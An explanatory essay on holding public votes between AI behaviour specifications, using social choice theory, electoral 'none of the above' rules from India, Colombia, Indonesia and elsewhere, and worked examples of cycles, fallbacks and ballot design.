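# Voting on how an AI should behave when "none of the above" can win

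## What is being voted on and what none of the above means

A behaviour specification is a written statement of how an AI system should act. The companies that build AI systems write these documents, and some researchers think more people should have a say in them. One way to do this is to hold a vote between rival specifications. The ballot can also include "none of the above" (N for short), for voters who reject every specification.

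"None of the above" can get more first-choice votes than any specification even when most voters would have been content with something on the list. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has dealt with such problems since the eighteenth century, mostly in elections for office. Its methods also apply to specifications, once it is clear what the voters are choosing between.

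### The text

A current example is the Model Spec of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of these, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but they often conflict, and a specification has to settle the trade-offs.

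OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company does this. Every policy in the Model Spec, and every instruction the model receives, has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Some rules are hard, meaning that no user or developer can switch them off, such as the rule against helping someone make a bomb. Others are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. For example, there is a default against abuse, but a user who wants the model to make fun of them can generally have it do so. The Model Spec also contains short worked cases. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

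Moving a single clause between these levels changes what people would be voting for. thezvi reports that in the October revision OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects (how an AI agent should handle the unwanted or irreversible consequences of its actions) from the top level to one where a user can explicitly override it. Sensible people could vote either way on that. Specifications from different companies differ even more. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and character that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and thezvi contrasts that emphasis on character with OpenAI's preference for rules of action.

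A vote for a specification is a vote for how a model should behave, and the model may not behave that way. OpenAI says its models do not fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the text or teach something nobody intended, and a model that behaves well in training can behave differently in new situations. The Spec also covers only the model, while the whole product includes monitoring, usage policies and features such as memory. OpenAI addresses the risks of dangerous capabilities in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. So a voter can agree with every line of a specification and still doubt that the system will be safe to use.

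### The text and the decision to deploy

That doubt bears on a different decision, whether the system should run at all. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify the steps in developing an AI system where the people affected could have a say. They put authorisation first, before anybody collects data or sets a training objective. They note that in some settings people may regard any use of AI as harmful or unethical. Redrafting the specification would not satisfy someone who holds that view.

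In practice, too, the two decisions are separate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the launch of the model GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August as separate entries. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. It could decide to stop running that version without deciding what the Spec should contain.

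OpenAI does not currently put either decision to a public vote. Anyone on the staff can propose changes to the Spec, and a broad set of people from across OpenAI's departments approves the final text. But suppose a wider group did vote, on a ballot that listed several specifications and N. One voter thinks the second specification is excellent but the system is too dangerous to release under any specification. Another wants the system released as soon as possible but thinks all the drafts are badly written. Both have a reason to choose N, and nobody could tell from the count which reason a voter had.

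It therefore helps to define N narrowly, as a rejection of the listed specifications. Whether a win for N also keeps the system switched off depends on the fallback, which is the consequence the organisers set for such a win before the vote.

### What a vote for N is not

Voting for "none of the above" (N) differs from abstaining, because a voter who abstains leaves the decision to everyone else, while a voter for N opposes the whole list. Suppose 40 people vote for the only specification on offer, 30 vote for N and 30 abstain. The specification wins a majority, with 40 of the 70 votes cast. If the 30 who abstained had voted for N, the specification would have lost by 40 votes to 60.

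A spoiled ballot has the same effect on the total as staying at home, and it is harder to interpret. British counting officers put protest votes in the same category as other papers on which the voter's intention is uncertain. Some places have arrangements in between. French officials, for example, count blank papers separately and report them in the results, but leave them out of the votes cast, the total in which a candidate needs a majority. A French blank vote therefore makes dissatisfaction visible but is not a vote for N in the sense used here.

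Indifference describes how a voter compares the specifications with each other. It doesn't show whether the voter would accept any of them, which is what N is for. Someone who sees no difference between three drafts may be happy with all three or may want none of them.

The confusion most likely to do damage is between N and the status quo, because refusing a change looks so much like endorsing what is already there. On 28 October 2026 OpenAI's status quo was the Model Spec of 18 August, a specific document that included guidance on how a model should handle false premises and relate to teenagers. Imagine a vote that day on whether to adopt the October version. Some voters might have preferred the August version, and others might have disliked both. If the ballot had offered only the October version and N, both groups would have chosen N, for incompatible reasons. If it had also listed the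 August version, the first group could have ranked that version at the top, and the second could have put N above both.

### Rankings with a dividing line

In the standard model of voting, each voter ranks all the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives three conditions for a ranking. It must be complete, which means the voter places one option above the other in every pair of different options. It must be transitive, which means a voter who ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z. And no option can rank above itself. A profile lists how many voters submitted each ranking.

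Voters rank N along with the specifications, so adding it needs no new mathematics. A specification is acceptable to a voter if the voter ranks it above N, and unacceptable if the voter ranks it below. If x P_i y means that voter i ranks x above y, then a specification x is acceptable to i exactly when x P_i N. With three specifications and N, there are 24 possible rankings, and N can come anywhere from first, if the voter finds no specification acceptable, to last, if the voter finds all of them acceptable.

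The model does not represent indifference or strength of feeling. A voter who is indifferent between two drafts has to order them arbitrarily, and a voter who barely tolerates a specification may submit the same ranking as one who admires it. "Acceptable" here means better than whatever would happen if N won, so a change in the fallback can change which drafts a voter counts as acceptable, even if the voter's opinion of the drafts stays the same. The model also assumes, for now, that people rank the options sincerely.

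### Ways of being ahead

A vote between one specification and N has only two options. *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* (Miller, 1997) describes a theorem about such votes, which Kenneth May proved in 1952. Simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, avoids deadlock except in an exact tie, and never lets a vote count against the option it supports. A group that wants to make deployment harder than refusal, say by requiring two thirds in favour, no longer treats both options alike, but it may have good reasons for that.

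With three or more options, "ahead" can mean several things. Miller illustrates them with 100 voters and three British parties.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Labour | Liberal | Conservative |
| 20 | Liberal | Conservative | Labour |
| 34 | Conservative | Liberal | Labour |

Labour has a plurality, meaning more first choices than any other option. It does not have a majority, which would take more than half of the first choices, here at least 51. A plurality depends only on first choices, not on the rest of the ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the option with the plurality is first for 8 of 21 voters and last for the other 13.

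A pairwise majority vote compares two options at a time by counting how many voters rank each above the other. Here Liberal beats Conservative by 66 to 34, because the 46 Labour voters and the 20 Liberal voters all rank Liberal higher. Liberal also beats Labour by 54 to 46, and Conservative beats Labour by the same margin. An option that beats every other this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed the test. Liberal is the Condorcet winner even though it has the fewest first choices.

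There may be no Condorcet winner. If the 34 Conservative voters instead rank Labour above Liberal, Labour beats Liberal 80 to 20, while Liberal still beats Conservative 66 to 34 and Conservative still beats Labour 54 to 46. This is a cycle, in which each of the three loses to one of the others. Every voter's ranking is transitive, but each majority is made up of different people, so the majority preferences need not be.

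Miller explains that a cycle cannot occur if the voters agree on how the options line up from left to right and each prefers options closer to their own position. Duncan Black proved this in the 1940s. Specifications can often be arranged from permissive to cautious, but when N is also an option, that ordering no longer guarantees that there will be no cycle.

### One hundred voters and three specifications

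Suppose 100 people are voting on three specifications for how an AI agent should act. P, the permissive one, lets the agent take any lawful step that serves the user's request. B, the balanced one, requires the agent to check with the user before doing anything irreversible. C, the cautious one, requires it to check before every step that affects the outside world. The ballot also includes N, "none of the above", and the voters rank all four options.

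| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Acceptable to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | N | C | B | P | nothing |
| 26 | P | B | N | C | P and B |
| 22 | C | B | N | P | C and B |
| 18 | B | C | N | P | B and C |

The 34 voters in the first row reject all three specifications, but if the group adopts one anyway, they want it to be the cautious one. The 26 in the second row want a capable agent, find B acceptable, and would rather adopt none of the three than adopt C.

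N has the plurality, with 34 first choices against 26 for P, 22 for C and 18 for B. Yet 66 of the 100 voters find B acceptable, 18 who rank it first and 48 who rank it second. A plurality count includes only first choices. Every voter who accepts any specification accepts B, and it is the only one that is majority-acceptable, meaning that more than half the voters rank it above N. C is acceptable to 40 voters and P to 26.

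The next table shows all the pairwise comparisons. Each entry is the number of voters who rank the row's option above the column's option.

| | P | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| B | 74 | – | 44 | 66 |
| C | 74 | 56 | – | 40 |
| N | 74 | 34 | 60 | – |

P loses to each of the other three by 74 to 26. Those three form a cycle, with B beating N by 66 to 34, N beating C by 60 to 40, and C beating B by 56 to 44, so there is no Condorcet winner.

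The cycle comes entirely from N. Without N, the voters' rankings fit a scale from permissive to cautious, since nobody puts B last. Black's theorem rules out cycles in that case, and majorities rank C above B and B above P. But N has no fixed place on the scale. The 34 voters who refuse everything see C as the closest option to N, while the 26 who favour P rank N between B and C.

The 34 voters who refuse every specification also decide the contest between B and C. The other 66 prefer B by 44 to 22, but C wins in the full table because all 34 rank it higher, although they would adopt neither. If the 34 had not voted, the cycle would also have disappeared, and B would have beaten P by 40 to 26 and N by 66 to 0, as well as C.

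## Deciding in advance what happens if none of the above wins

N has 34 first choices in the 100-voter example, more than any of the three specifications. Whether N wins depends on the share of the vote the organisers require. If it wins, the fallback determines which specification the agent runs on the next day, or whether it runs at all. The organisers need to set both the required share and the fallback before the vote, because afterwards they will know which choices give the result they want.

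Election law already contains a range of answers.

| Where | What N needs to win | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | It cannot win | The candidate with the most votes takes office |
| India, national elections | It cannot win | The candidate with the most votes takes office |
| Colombia, elections for mayor and governor | More than half of the valid votes | One new election, with new candidates |
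| Indonesia, local elections with a single candidate | At least half of the valid votes | The government appoints an acting official until another election |
| Maharashtra (an Indian state), municipal elections | More votes than any candidate | One new election, in which the same candidates may stand |
| Bangladesh, under a law of 2008 | At least half of the votes cast | A by-election |
| Peru | Two thirds of voters leaving the ballot blank | The vote is void |

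### What share of the vote N needs

In the example, N's 34 first choices would be enough to win under Maharashtra's rule, but they would fall well short of the half that Colombia and Bangladesh require and the two thirds that Peru requires.

Under a plurality rule like Maharashtra's, N's chances depend on how many specifications are on the list. N leads in the example only because the 66 voters who accept B split their first choices among three drafts. If the organisers had listed only B, all 66 would have chosen it, and N would have lost 66 to 34.

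Requiring N to win a majority can cause the opposite problem. Suppose 49 of 100 voters choose N, and the other 51 split evenly between P, B and C and accept only the draft they chose. N falls short of a majority, so the group adopts a specification that 17 people accept and 83 reject.

Real elections can fall between the two thresholds. In a village election in Khavadi, Maharashtra, N received 210 of the 441 valid votes and the winning candidate received 130. N was 80 votes ahead of the winner but 11 short of a majority. The problem doesn't arise when there is only one candidate, because whichever side gets more votes also gets more than half, unless they tie. Indonesia's rule covers these single-candidate elections.

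A rule that sets N's threshold as a share of the vote must also specify which votes make up the total. Indian officials count votes for N but class them as invalid, so a threshold for N could not be based on the total of valid votes. In Spain a blank ballot counts as valid, which raises the number of votes a party needs to reach the 3% or 5% required for seats. A voter who casts a blank ballot to reject every party therefore makes it slightly harder for small parties to win seats, probably without meaning to.

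India's Supreme Court has discussed figures below half. At a hearing in February 2026, the judges asked what the remedy should be if 35% of the voters in a constituency did not want the candidate, according to Hindustan Times' *Hardly made an impact in 10 years*. *Has The Quality Of The Candidates Chosen Improved* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant said 35% of the vote is on average enough to win a seat, and imagined a candidate whom 45% had voted against. The comparison is fair, since a candidate can win under plurality rule with much less than half the vote. But it does not settle what share of the vote N should need, because the 65% who did not choose the winner may have been content with that candidate as a second choice.

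### What a win leads to

N is non-binding if officials only report the votes for it, and binding if no listed option can be adopted when N wins. It is non-binding in Indian national elections, where the Election Commission has stated that the leading candidate takes the seat even if N receives more votes. In the Indore constituency in 2024, after opponents withdrew at the last moment, N came second with 218,674 votes to the winner's 1,226,751. The same candidate would have taken the seat if those totals had been reversed.

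Under a 2009 legislative act in Colombia, if blank votes make up an absolute majority in an election for mayor or governor, or in the first round for president, officials must repeat the election once with new candidates. In 2011, 56.7% of voters in the municipality of Bello chose the blank option over the only candidate for mayor, so the election had to be held again.

When an Indonesian election has only one candidate, voters choose between that candidate and an empty box. In Makassar's 2018 mayoral election, the empty box received more than 300,000 votes, 35,000 more than the sole candidate, and the city did not hold its repeat election until 2020. In 2024 the empty box also won in the city of Pangkalpinang and in Bangka Regency. As in Makassar, Law 10 of 2016 put a government appointee in charge of each until another election, in which the defeated candidate could stand again.

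Maharashtra's rule came out of a 2018 review of local elections by its State Election Commission. National election law does not cover these elections, so states can set their own rules. The commission found several villages where N had received more votes than the winning candidate. In Khugaon Khurd, for example, the new village head had 120 votes and N had 627. That November the commission ordered that a municipal election be rerun whenever N comes first. If N comes first again, the candidate with the most votes wins.

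Two other places put N on the ballot, or tried to, without deciding what a win would mean. In Kazakhstan's 2022 presidential election, N came second with 5.8% of the vote. The justice minister then said these votes would serve only as evidence of turnout, because no legislation gave them any other effect. The Bangsamoro region of the Philippines included N in its electoral code but left it unclear what would happen if N won. Removing the option was proposed because a win could have left a position vacant, and an amendment removed it in January 2026, before anyone had used it.

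### Consent and the empty seat

The main argument for a binding N is that people cannot meaningfully consent to something they have no way of refusing, and a non-binding N only lets them complain. A company could hold a vote and then announce that its users had consented to the winning specification, but the announcement would not mean much if no result could have stopped the company from adopting one of its drafts.

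Making N binding does not get everybody's consent either. When B beats N by 66 to 34, the 34 have to live with a specification they refused. The group gains a collective veto, which is worth having but is less than the word "consent" suggests.

Another, more practical argument is that people need a reason to choose N. Live Hindustan's *भारत में सभी को देने होंगे वोट?*, a Hindi news report, describes lawyers telling the Supreme Court that choosing N has no benefit while it has no consequences, and that giving it consequences would lead more people to vote.

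The judges were doubtful about N's record, and asked whether the quality of candidates had improved in the more than ten years India had used it. I don't think we can learn much about a binding N from the answer, because N is non-binding in national elections and parties lose nothing when voters choose it. There is little evidence about a binding N, but some of it is encouraging. In the 1990 Soviet elections, voters could cross out every name, which led to new elections with new candidates in 200 races, and more than 100 Communist incumbents lost.

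The stronger objection is that a win for N could leave a seat empty. It arose in a case about candidates with no opponent. Under Section 53(2) of India's Representation of the People Act, such a candidate takes the seat without a poll, so nobody can vote for N. ThePrint's *Plea in SC pushes for voters’ right to use NOTA* (NOTA is the Indian abbreviation for N) explains that the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank in Delhi, has challenged that provision. The centre argues that it defeats the right to cast a neutral or negative vote. The judges replied that accepting the argument might create a legislative vacuum, since N is "not a person but a situation which cannot fill up a seat".

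The objection has force because a constituency without a representative has no vote in parliament, and its residents have nobody to take their problems to. Reruns also cost money. When earlier petitioners asked for them in 2016 and 2017, the court called the idea unworkable and described an Indian election as "a very serious and expensive business".

The case is still open, as far as news reports show. The Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Cases* (2024) lists it as Writ Petition 677 of 2024. The court asked the government and the Election Commission to respond in October 2024, according to Bar and Bench's *Plea before Supreme Court against 'unopposed' election of sole candidates*. In August 2025 the judges sounded sympathetic, asking whether the "invisible will" of voters who reject a lone candidate should be defeated (Jain, 2025, *Can Voters Be Denied NOTA Option In Elections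 With Only One Candidate?*).

By February 2026 the court was hearing the case together with a petition from the author Shiv Khera, and the judges were worried about the vacuum that a win for "none of the above" could leave. The government called the question academic, because hardly any candidate has won unopposed since 1991. The petitioners counted 26 such cases since 1952. The Attorney General argued that Parliament should decide what happens if "none of the above" wins. Roy's *Has NOTA improved quality of leaders?* reports that the court adjourned the matter to April, while Saxena gives the next date as 17 March. The court appears not to have ruled by November 2026.

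### Limiting the number of reruns

In Colombia and Maharashtra, N can force only one new election, so the seat stays empty for a few months at most. Indonesia puts an appointee in the post, which keeps the office running but gives it to someone the voters did not choose.

The drawback of limiting repeat elections is that "none of the above" stops being binding in the second election. Suppose 60% of the voters in a Colombian town leave their ballots blank in both elections, and in the second, three candidates get 15%, 13% and 12%. The candidate with 15% becomes mayor, even though most voters rejected every candidate both times.

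A limit also affects how people behave in the first election. In Maharashtra, rejected candidates may stand again, so a party that expects to lose to N can put up the same candidate twice, knowing that the second election will produce a winner however many votes N gets. Colombia makes this harder by requiring new candidates for mayor and governor. But the new candidates may be no better, so a voter who dislikes the first list has to weigh it against an unknown second list that voters cannot reject.

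For a specification, the same loophole would let a company respond to a win for N by changing a few words and holding the vote again. A limit on redrafts therefore needs a rule about how much the new list must differ from the old one, or about who writes it.

### Fallbacks for an AI system

An AI company has more fallback options than an electoral commission. It can keep the old specification in force if N wins, just as existing law continues when a legislature votes down a bill. The judges' objection then mostly no longer applies, because there is no equivalent of an empty seat.

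Keeping the old specification has limits, though. A new kind of system may not have one, and an existing one may not cover what the latest model can do. OpenAI released the August and October versions of its Model Spec about ten weeks apart. If revisions are needed that often, a specification kept for a year because N won could be badly out of date. Voters for N may also have been objecting to the old specification.

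A second fallback is to withhold the model. Of the four fallbacks discussed here, only this one guarantees the result wanted by someone who thinks the system is too dangerous to release under any specification. It is worst for people who want to use the system, especially if they already rely on it. Declining to launch a model is much easier than switching off one that people have built their work around, so the organisers should say which they mean by withholding.

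They could instead promise a redraft, the equivalent of a rerun, but that leaves open which specification the model follows in the meantime and what happens if N wins again. Elections that limit reruns give the job to the leading candidate once the limit is reached, because someone has to do it. A vote on specifications can respect the second refusal as well as the first, by falling back on the old text or keeping the model switched off.

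Finally, the company might decide for itself. A win for N is then non-binding unless the company has promised not to adopt any of the listed drafts. A vote for N is in effect a vote to let the company choose, which is an odd result for people who voted for N in protest.

A complete rule might combine these. If more than half the voters choose N, the August specification would stay in force for 90 days while an outside panel writes a new list. If N wins again, the August specification would continue until the next annual vote. Similarly, the software project Debian makes proposals compete with a default option, and delegates at the US Libertarian Party's 2024 convention could choose N over their last remaining candidate.

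### Why voters need to know the fallback

Whether a voter finds a draft acceptable depends on what happens if "none of the above" wins. Voters who don't know this fallback have to guess, and two people who agree about every draft can submit different rankings because they guessed differently.

Voters' guesses about what happens if N wins can decide the result. The 26 voters in the example who want a capable agent rank the options P, B, N, C. This makes sense if they expect a win for N to lead to a redraft, since the next list might contain something better than C. Now suppose the organisers announce that a win for N means withholding the agent, and only these voters change their ranking. Even C, which keeps stopping to ask permission, is more useful to them than no agent, so they switch to P, B, C, N.

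| Comparison | If N means a redraft | If N means no agent |
|---|---|---|
| C against N | 40 to 60 | 66 to 34 |
| C against B | 56 to 44 | 56 to 44 |
| C against P | 74 to 26 | 74 to 26 |

If the fallback is a redraft, there is no Condorcet winner, because C loses to N. If the fallback is to have no agent, C beats every other option and so is the Condorcet winner, even though the voters' opinions of P, B and C haven't changed.

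If the organisers announce nothing, the result depends on how many of the 26 guess that the agent will be withheld. If just 11 do, C's support against N rises from 40 votes to 51. The count would then show that a majority accepts C, though some of those voters would accept it only because of a guess about the company's plans.

If the fallback is a redraft, voters who know this still have to estimate what it is worth to them. Suppose a voter gives B 6 points out of 10 and thinks a redraft is equally likely to produce something worth 8 or something worth 2. The redraft is worth 5 on average, so the voter should rank B above N. If the chance of the better draft were three in four, the redraft would be worth 6.5, and the voter should rank N above B. Knowing who will write the next draft and how long they will take therefore helps voters decide, just as reading the current drafts does.

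### How the fallback changes a bargain

People usually negotiate over a specification before anyone votes on it, and the fallback affects those negotiations too. The standard model of such negotiations, published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, requires more information than a ranking contains because it depends on how much each side gains from an agreement.

Suppose two groups have to agree on P, B or C. One wants a capable agent and the other is mainly worried about safety. Each group scores every draft out of 10.

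| | Capability group | Safety group |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 10 |

If they fail to agree, they get the fallback, which is also worth some number of points to each. Call these d₁ for the capability group and d₂ for the safety group. Neither group will sign up to a draft that is worse for it than the fallback. Among the drafts that remain, Nash's rule picks the draft x that makes the product

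(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

as large as possible, where u₁(x) and u₂(x) are the points the two groups give to x. Multiplying the gains favours drafts from which both groups gain something, since a gain close to zero for either one makes the whole product small. It also means that nobody can get a better deal by using a bigger scale. If one group doubled all its points, including those for the fallback, every product would double and the same draft would win.

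Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as treating the parties symmetrically and never choosing an agreement when another would be better for both. His proof assumes that the parties can also agree on a lottery between options. The example leaves out lotteries because the groups need to end up with one text.

We can compare three hypothetical fallbacks. The first is an old, fairly permissive specification, worth 6 points to the capability group and 1 to the safety group. If it stays when talks fail, P gives the capability group a gain of 10 − 6 = 4 and the safety group a gain of 3 − 1 = 2, for a product of 8. B gives gains of 1 and 5, for a product of 5. The capability group rejects C because it prefers the old specification. The second fallback is a redraft, worth 2 points to each group because both dislike the delay. The third is withholding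 the model, worth 0 to the capability group and 5 to the safety group. The table gives the product for each draft, with a dash where either group would refuse it.

| Fallback | d₁, d₂ | P | B | C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old specification stays | 6, 1 | 8 | 5 | – | P |
| A redraft follows | 2, 2 | 8 | 20 | 16 | B |
| The model is withheld | 0, 5 | – | 7 | 20 | C |

Each fallback leads to a different specification, even though neither group has changed its mind about any draft. A group that does fairly well when talks fail can hold out for more, and the other group has to give way to get an agreement. The capability group can hold out when the fallback is to keep a permissive text in force, and the safety group can when the fallback is to keep the model off.

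The points are invented, and real negotiators don't multiply their gains together, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It gives whoever sets the fallback a good deal of power over the outcome. A company could, for example, get a poor draft accepted by choosing a fallback that most voters dread. The effect is also a reason to fix the fallback before drafting starts, because drafters may make their compromises with a particular fallback in mind.

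## Writing the list of options and designing the ballot

What happens if "none of the above" wins affects how people vote, so the organisers should print it next to that option on the ballot. They also have to decide how many kinds of refusal to list, what marks voters can make, and whether to use the lower rankings of people who rank "none of the above" first.

### Wording the refusal

"None of the above" is convenient shorthand but a poor ballot label. If a voting website shuffles the options so that none benefits from being listed first, the label could appear first, with no options above it. It also leaves out what happens if it wins. A clearer version might read: "Adopt none of these specifications. If this option wins, the August specification stays in force for 90 days while an outside panel writes a new list."

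The label for "none of the above" shouldn't include a reason. "None of these is safe enough" would exclude voters who reject every draft because they think it would make the agent too cautious to be useful.

People who regularly vote with a default option can still disagree about what it means. Debian's developers rank proposals along with an option called "further discussion". Hertzog (2006), in *About the “condorcet” votes*, described a colleague who had ranked it second in a vote about a documentation licence. Hertzog took this to mean "My option or none" and thought it too strong. He believed a developer should rank a proposal below "further discussion" only if it would hurt Debian. Another developer, Josselin Mouette, replied that the option means "do nothing", and that anyone who disagrees with a proposal would surely prefer to do nothing. A third, MJ Ray, said that it means trying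 again to find agreement.

Voters with the same opinions would fill out different ballots under these readings. A developer who mildly dislikes a proposal would rank it above "further discussion" if they followed Hertzog's advice, and below "further discussion" if they followed Mouette's. After Hertzog's explanation, the colleague decided to vote again. A ballot for specifications could avoid some of this inconsistency with one line of instructions: "Rank this option above every specification you would rather not see adopted, given what happens if this option wins."

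A single word in an answer option may affect how many people choose it, too. In the summer of 2016, the polling company Ipsos had Hillary Clinton about 10 points ahead of Donald Trump, while other pollsters had her about 5 ahead. Ipsos suspected that its answer option "Neither/Other" was causing the difference, and randomly assigned people to three versions of the question, with about 940 people for each. "Neither/Other" drew about five points more than "Other" alone. Ipsos concluded that the word "neither" led more soft supporters to choose the option. These were people who leaned towards a candidate but preferred not to choose one if they could avoid it. The unweighted answers to these two versions were almost identical, though, so the result depends on how Ipsos adjusted its sample to match the population.

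A voter who slightly prefers B might pick "neither" for the same reason. "Adopt none of these specifications" is probably less tempting to undecided voters, because it is clearly a decision with consequences.

### When to list more than one refusal

People who reject every draft may want to keep the present specification, have someone write new drafts, or stop the system from running. It makes sense to list any of these as a separate option if the organisers would carry it out and some voters would want it without wanting the others.

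The present specification usually passes this test because it has a text, like any draft, and can be listed under its date. "Do not deploy" passes only if the company has agreed to withhold the system when that option wins. N can then mean a redraft, which is what someone who wants none of the listed texts would naturally request.

The organisers could instead ask about deployment in a separate question. That works for a voter who opposes releasing the system under any specification, but not for one who would accept it only under C. This voter can't answer without knowing which specification will win. On a ranked ballot, they can put C first, followed by "do not deploy", B and P.

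Listing several refusals can split the refusal vote if each voter can make only one mark. Suppose that of the 34 voters in the example who refuse everything, 15 want to keep the present specification, 11 want a redraft and 8 want no deployment. P then comes first with 26 votes, ahead of C with 22 and B with 18, although 74 of the 100 voters find P unacceptable. A single-mark ballot should therefore have one box for N, followed by a question about what the voter wants instead, so that officials can count the 34 together and still report how their preferences differ.

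Ranked ballots work better when there are several refusal options, but the organisers have to say which one marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose a voter ranks the present specification first, B second and "do not deploy" third. This voter prefers B to no system but prefers the present specification to B, so B counts as acceptable only if "do not deploy" is the dividing line. The line should be whichever refusal takes effect if no specification wins.

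### Four kinds of ballot

The table shows what officials would learn about the 100 voters from four kinds of ballot, assuming everyone votes sincerely.

| Ballot | What officials learn | What they do not learn |
|---|---|---|
| A single mark | 34 choose N, 26 P, 22 C and 18 B | That 66 voters accept B |
| Approval (tick every option you accept) | 34 tick N, 26 tick P and B, 40 tick B and C | Who prefers B to C, and which draft the 34 mind least |
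| A ranking that includes N | The full order for all 100 | Whether a draft ranked above N is welcome or only better than the fallback |
| A ranking, plus yes or no on each specification | The full order, and which drafts each voter accepts | How strongly anyone feels |

The single-mark ballot is the easiest to fill in and count, but it is also the most likely to mislead here because it doesn't record how many voters accept B.

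Approval ballots fix that, but the 22 voters who prefer C to B hand in the same ballot as the 18 who prefer B to C. A missing tick is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the voter opposed the draft, was indifferent to it or never read it. Organisers can deal with this by offering three marks for each specification: for, against and neutral. Keeping a box for N also helps, because a voter who ticks nothing may have refused everything or skipped the page. The rules then need to cover voters who tick both N and B.

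Ranking the options, including N, takes voters more effort, especially with ten specifications instead of three, but the rankings can be used for any of the counts in this example.

Whether a yes or no for each specification adds information to a ranking that includes N depends on the question. Suppose "yes" means "better than what happens if N wins". There are 6 ways to rank three specifications, and a consistent voter says yes to none of them, or to the top one, two or all three, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 possible ballots. Placing N somewhere in the ranking gives the same 24, so the extra answers can only reveal mistakes, such as a yes to the voter's last choice and a no to the first.

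Yes-or-no questions about each option are more useful if "none of the above" (N) stays in the ranking and "yes" has a separate meaning, such as "I would be content for the agent to follow this text". For example, if a win for N means no agent, a text C might beat N by 66 votes to 34 with the help of 26 voters who want a capable agent. Those 26 could still say they would not be content with C, leaving 40 who say yes. The 26 would then be accepting C only because the fallback is worse. The organisers need to announce in advance which figure decides the result, because otherwise a company that likes C could quote the larger one.

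A pilot would help organisers choose between these formats. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, had the same survey participants vote by plurality, approval, scores and instant run-off (a count that eliminates the weakest candidates and transfers their votes). One group voted on four candidates and the other on nine. Organisers could run a similar trial with draft specifications and check whether each person's answers agree across ballots.

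### Whether rankings below N should count

C beats B head-to-head, but B would win that contest if officials ignored the lower rankings of the 34 voters who put N first. These voters don't accept C, and are only saying which draft they would mind least if the group overruled them.

There are two arguments for ignoring how the 34 ranked the drafts. These voters want none of the drafts, so it is odd for them to pick one for the 66 who do want an agent. They may also have given the order less thought. Someone who has rejected every draft might just number them in the order they appear on the page, which would help the one at the top. Shuffling the order for each voter removes that advantage, but it doesn't make anyone rank more carefully.

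But people who vote for N are still affected by the result. An agent that sends messages and moves money affects people who never chose to use it, and they have a legitimate interest in how often it has to stop and check. Ignoring how N voters rank the options below N would also give them a reason to misreport their views. A voter who wants N but fears P could help C defeat P only by ranking C above N, which would falsely indicate that they accept C. If 11 of the 34 did this, C would go from 40 acceptances to 51 and appear acceptable to a majority when it isn't.

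Rankings below N affect only the contests between specifications, not any specification's result against N. On balance it is better to count them in those contests, since people who were outvoted on whether to refuse still belong to the group. A group that finds this too generous could count them only in contests between specifications that a majority accepts. In the example, these rankings would then have no effect, because a majority accepts only B.

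The organisers must also decide whether voters may stop at N and leave the rest blank. Forcing people to rank options they object to produces some meaningless rankings and may put them off voting. If they are allowed to stop, the result depends on how many continue. For example, if 13 of the 34 stop at N and officials treat the blanks as ties, C's votes against B fall from 56 to 43, and B wins the comparison with 44.

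Voters may find the lower rankings easier to complete if the ballot invites them to start at the bottom, with the specification they would most like to stop. Su and Shenhav (2026) argue in *Rejection-based choices discourage people from opting out of voting* that people avoid choosing between bad candidates partly because they are used to looking for the best option, and bad options don't fit that goal. In two laboratory studies, participants tended to opt out of such choices, but the tendency disappeared when they had to reject the worst candidate instead. All 34 would put P at the bottom, which is useful to know even if they rank nothing else.

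### Where votes for N come from

The best evidence on what voters do with N comes from India, which has offered it in all national and state elections since September 2013. States elect their assemblies in different years, so some voted with N before others did. *None Of The Above* (Ujhelyi, Chatterjee and Szabó, 2020) compares changes in turnout between these two groups and estimates that N raised turnout by 2 to 3 percentage points in the average constituency. That is close to N's share of the vote, which suggests that most people who chose it would otherwise have stayed at home.

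Because ballots are secret, the researchers needed a model to learn more about individual voters. They adapted a method that economists use to infer shoppers' preferences from sales of competing products, treating candidates as the products and constituencies as the markets. They then simulated the same elections without the "none of the above" option. About two thirds of the people who chose it would have abstained. The rest would have scattered their votes among many candidates, so the option changed the winner in fewer than 0.5% of elections.

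The raw totals can make N's effect look much larger than it was. IGC's *None of the above*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that N's share was larger than the winner's margin in about 8% of the constituencies. N would have changed the result in all of these only if enough of its voters had otherwise backed the runner-up, and mostly they would not have.

Without a "none of the above" option, the voters who would have chosen it seem to do different things in different places. In a master's thesis on Ukraine's parliamentary elections from 2006 to 2012, Tyshkovskyi found that small parties gained votes after the country abolished its version of the option, while turnout and the number of spoiled ballots did not change. This suggests that Ukrainians who had used the option kept voting and switched to small parties.

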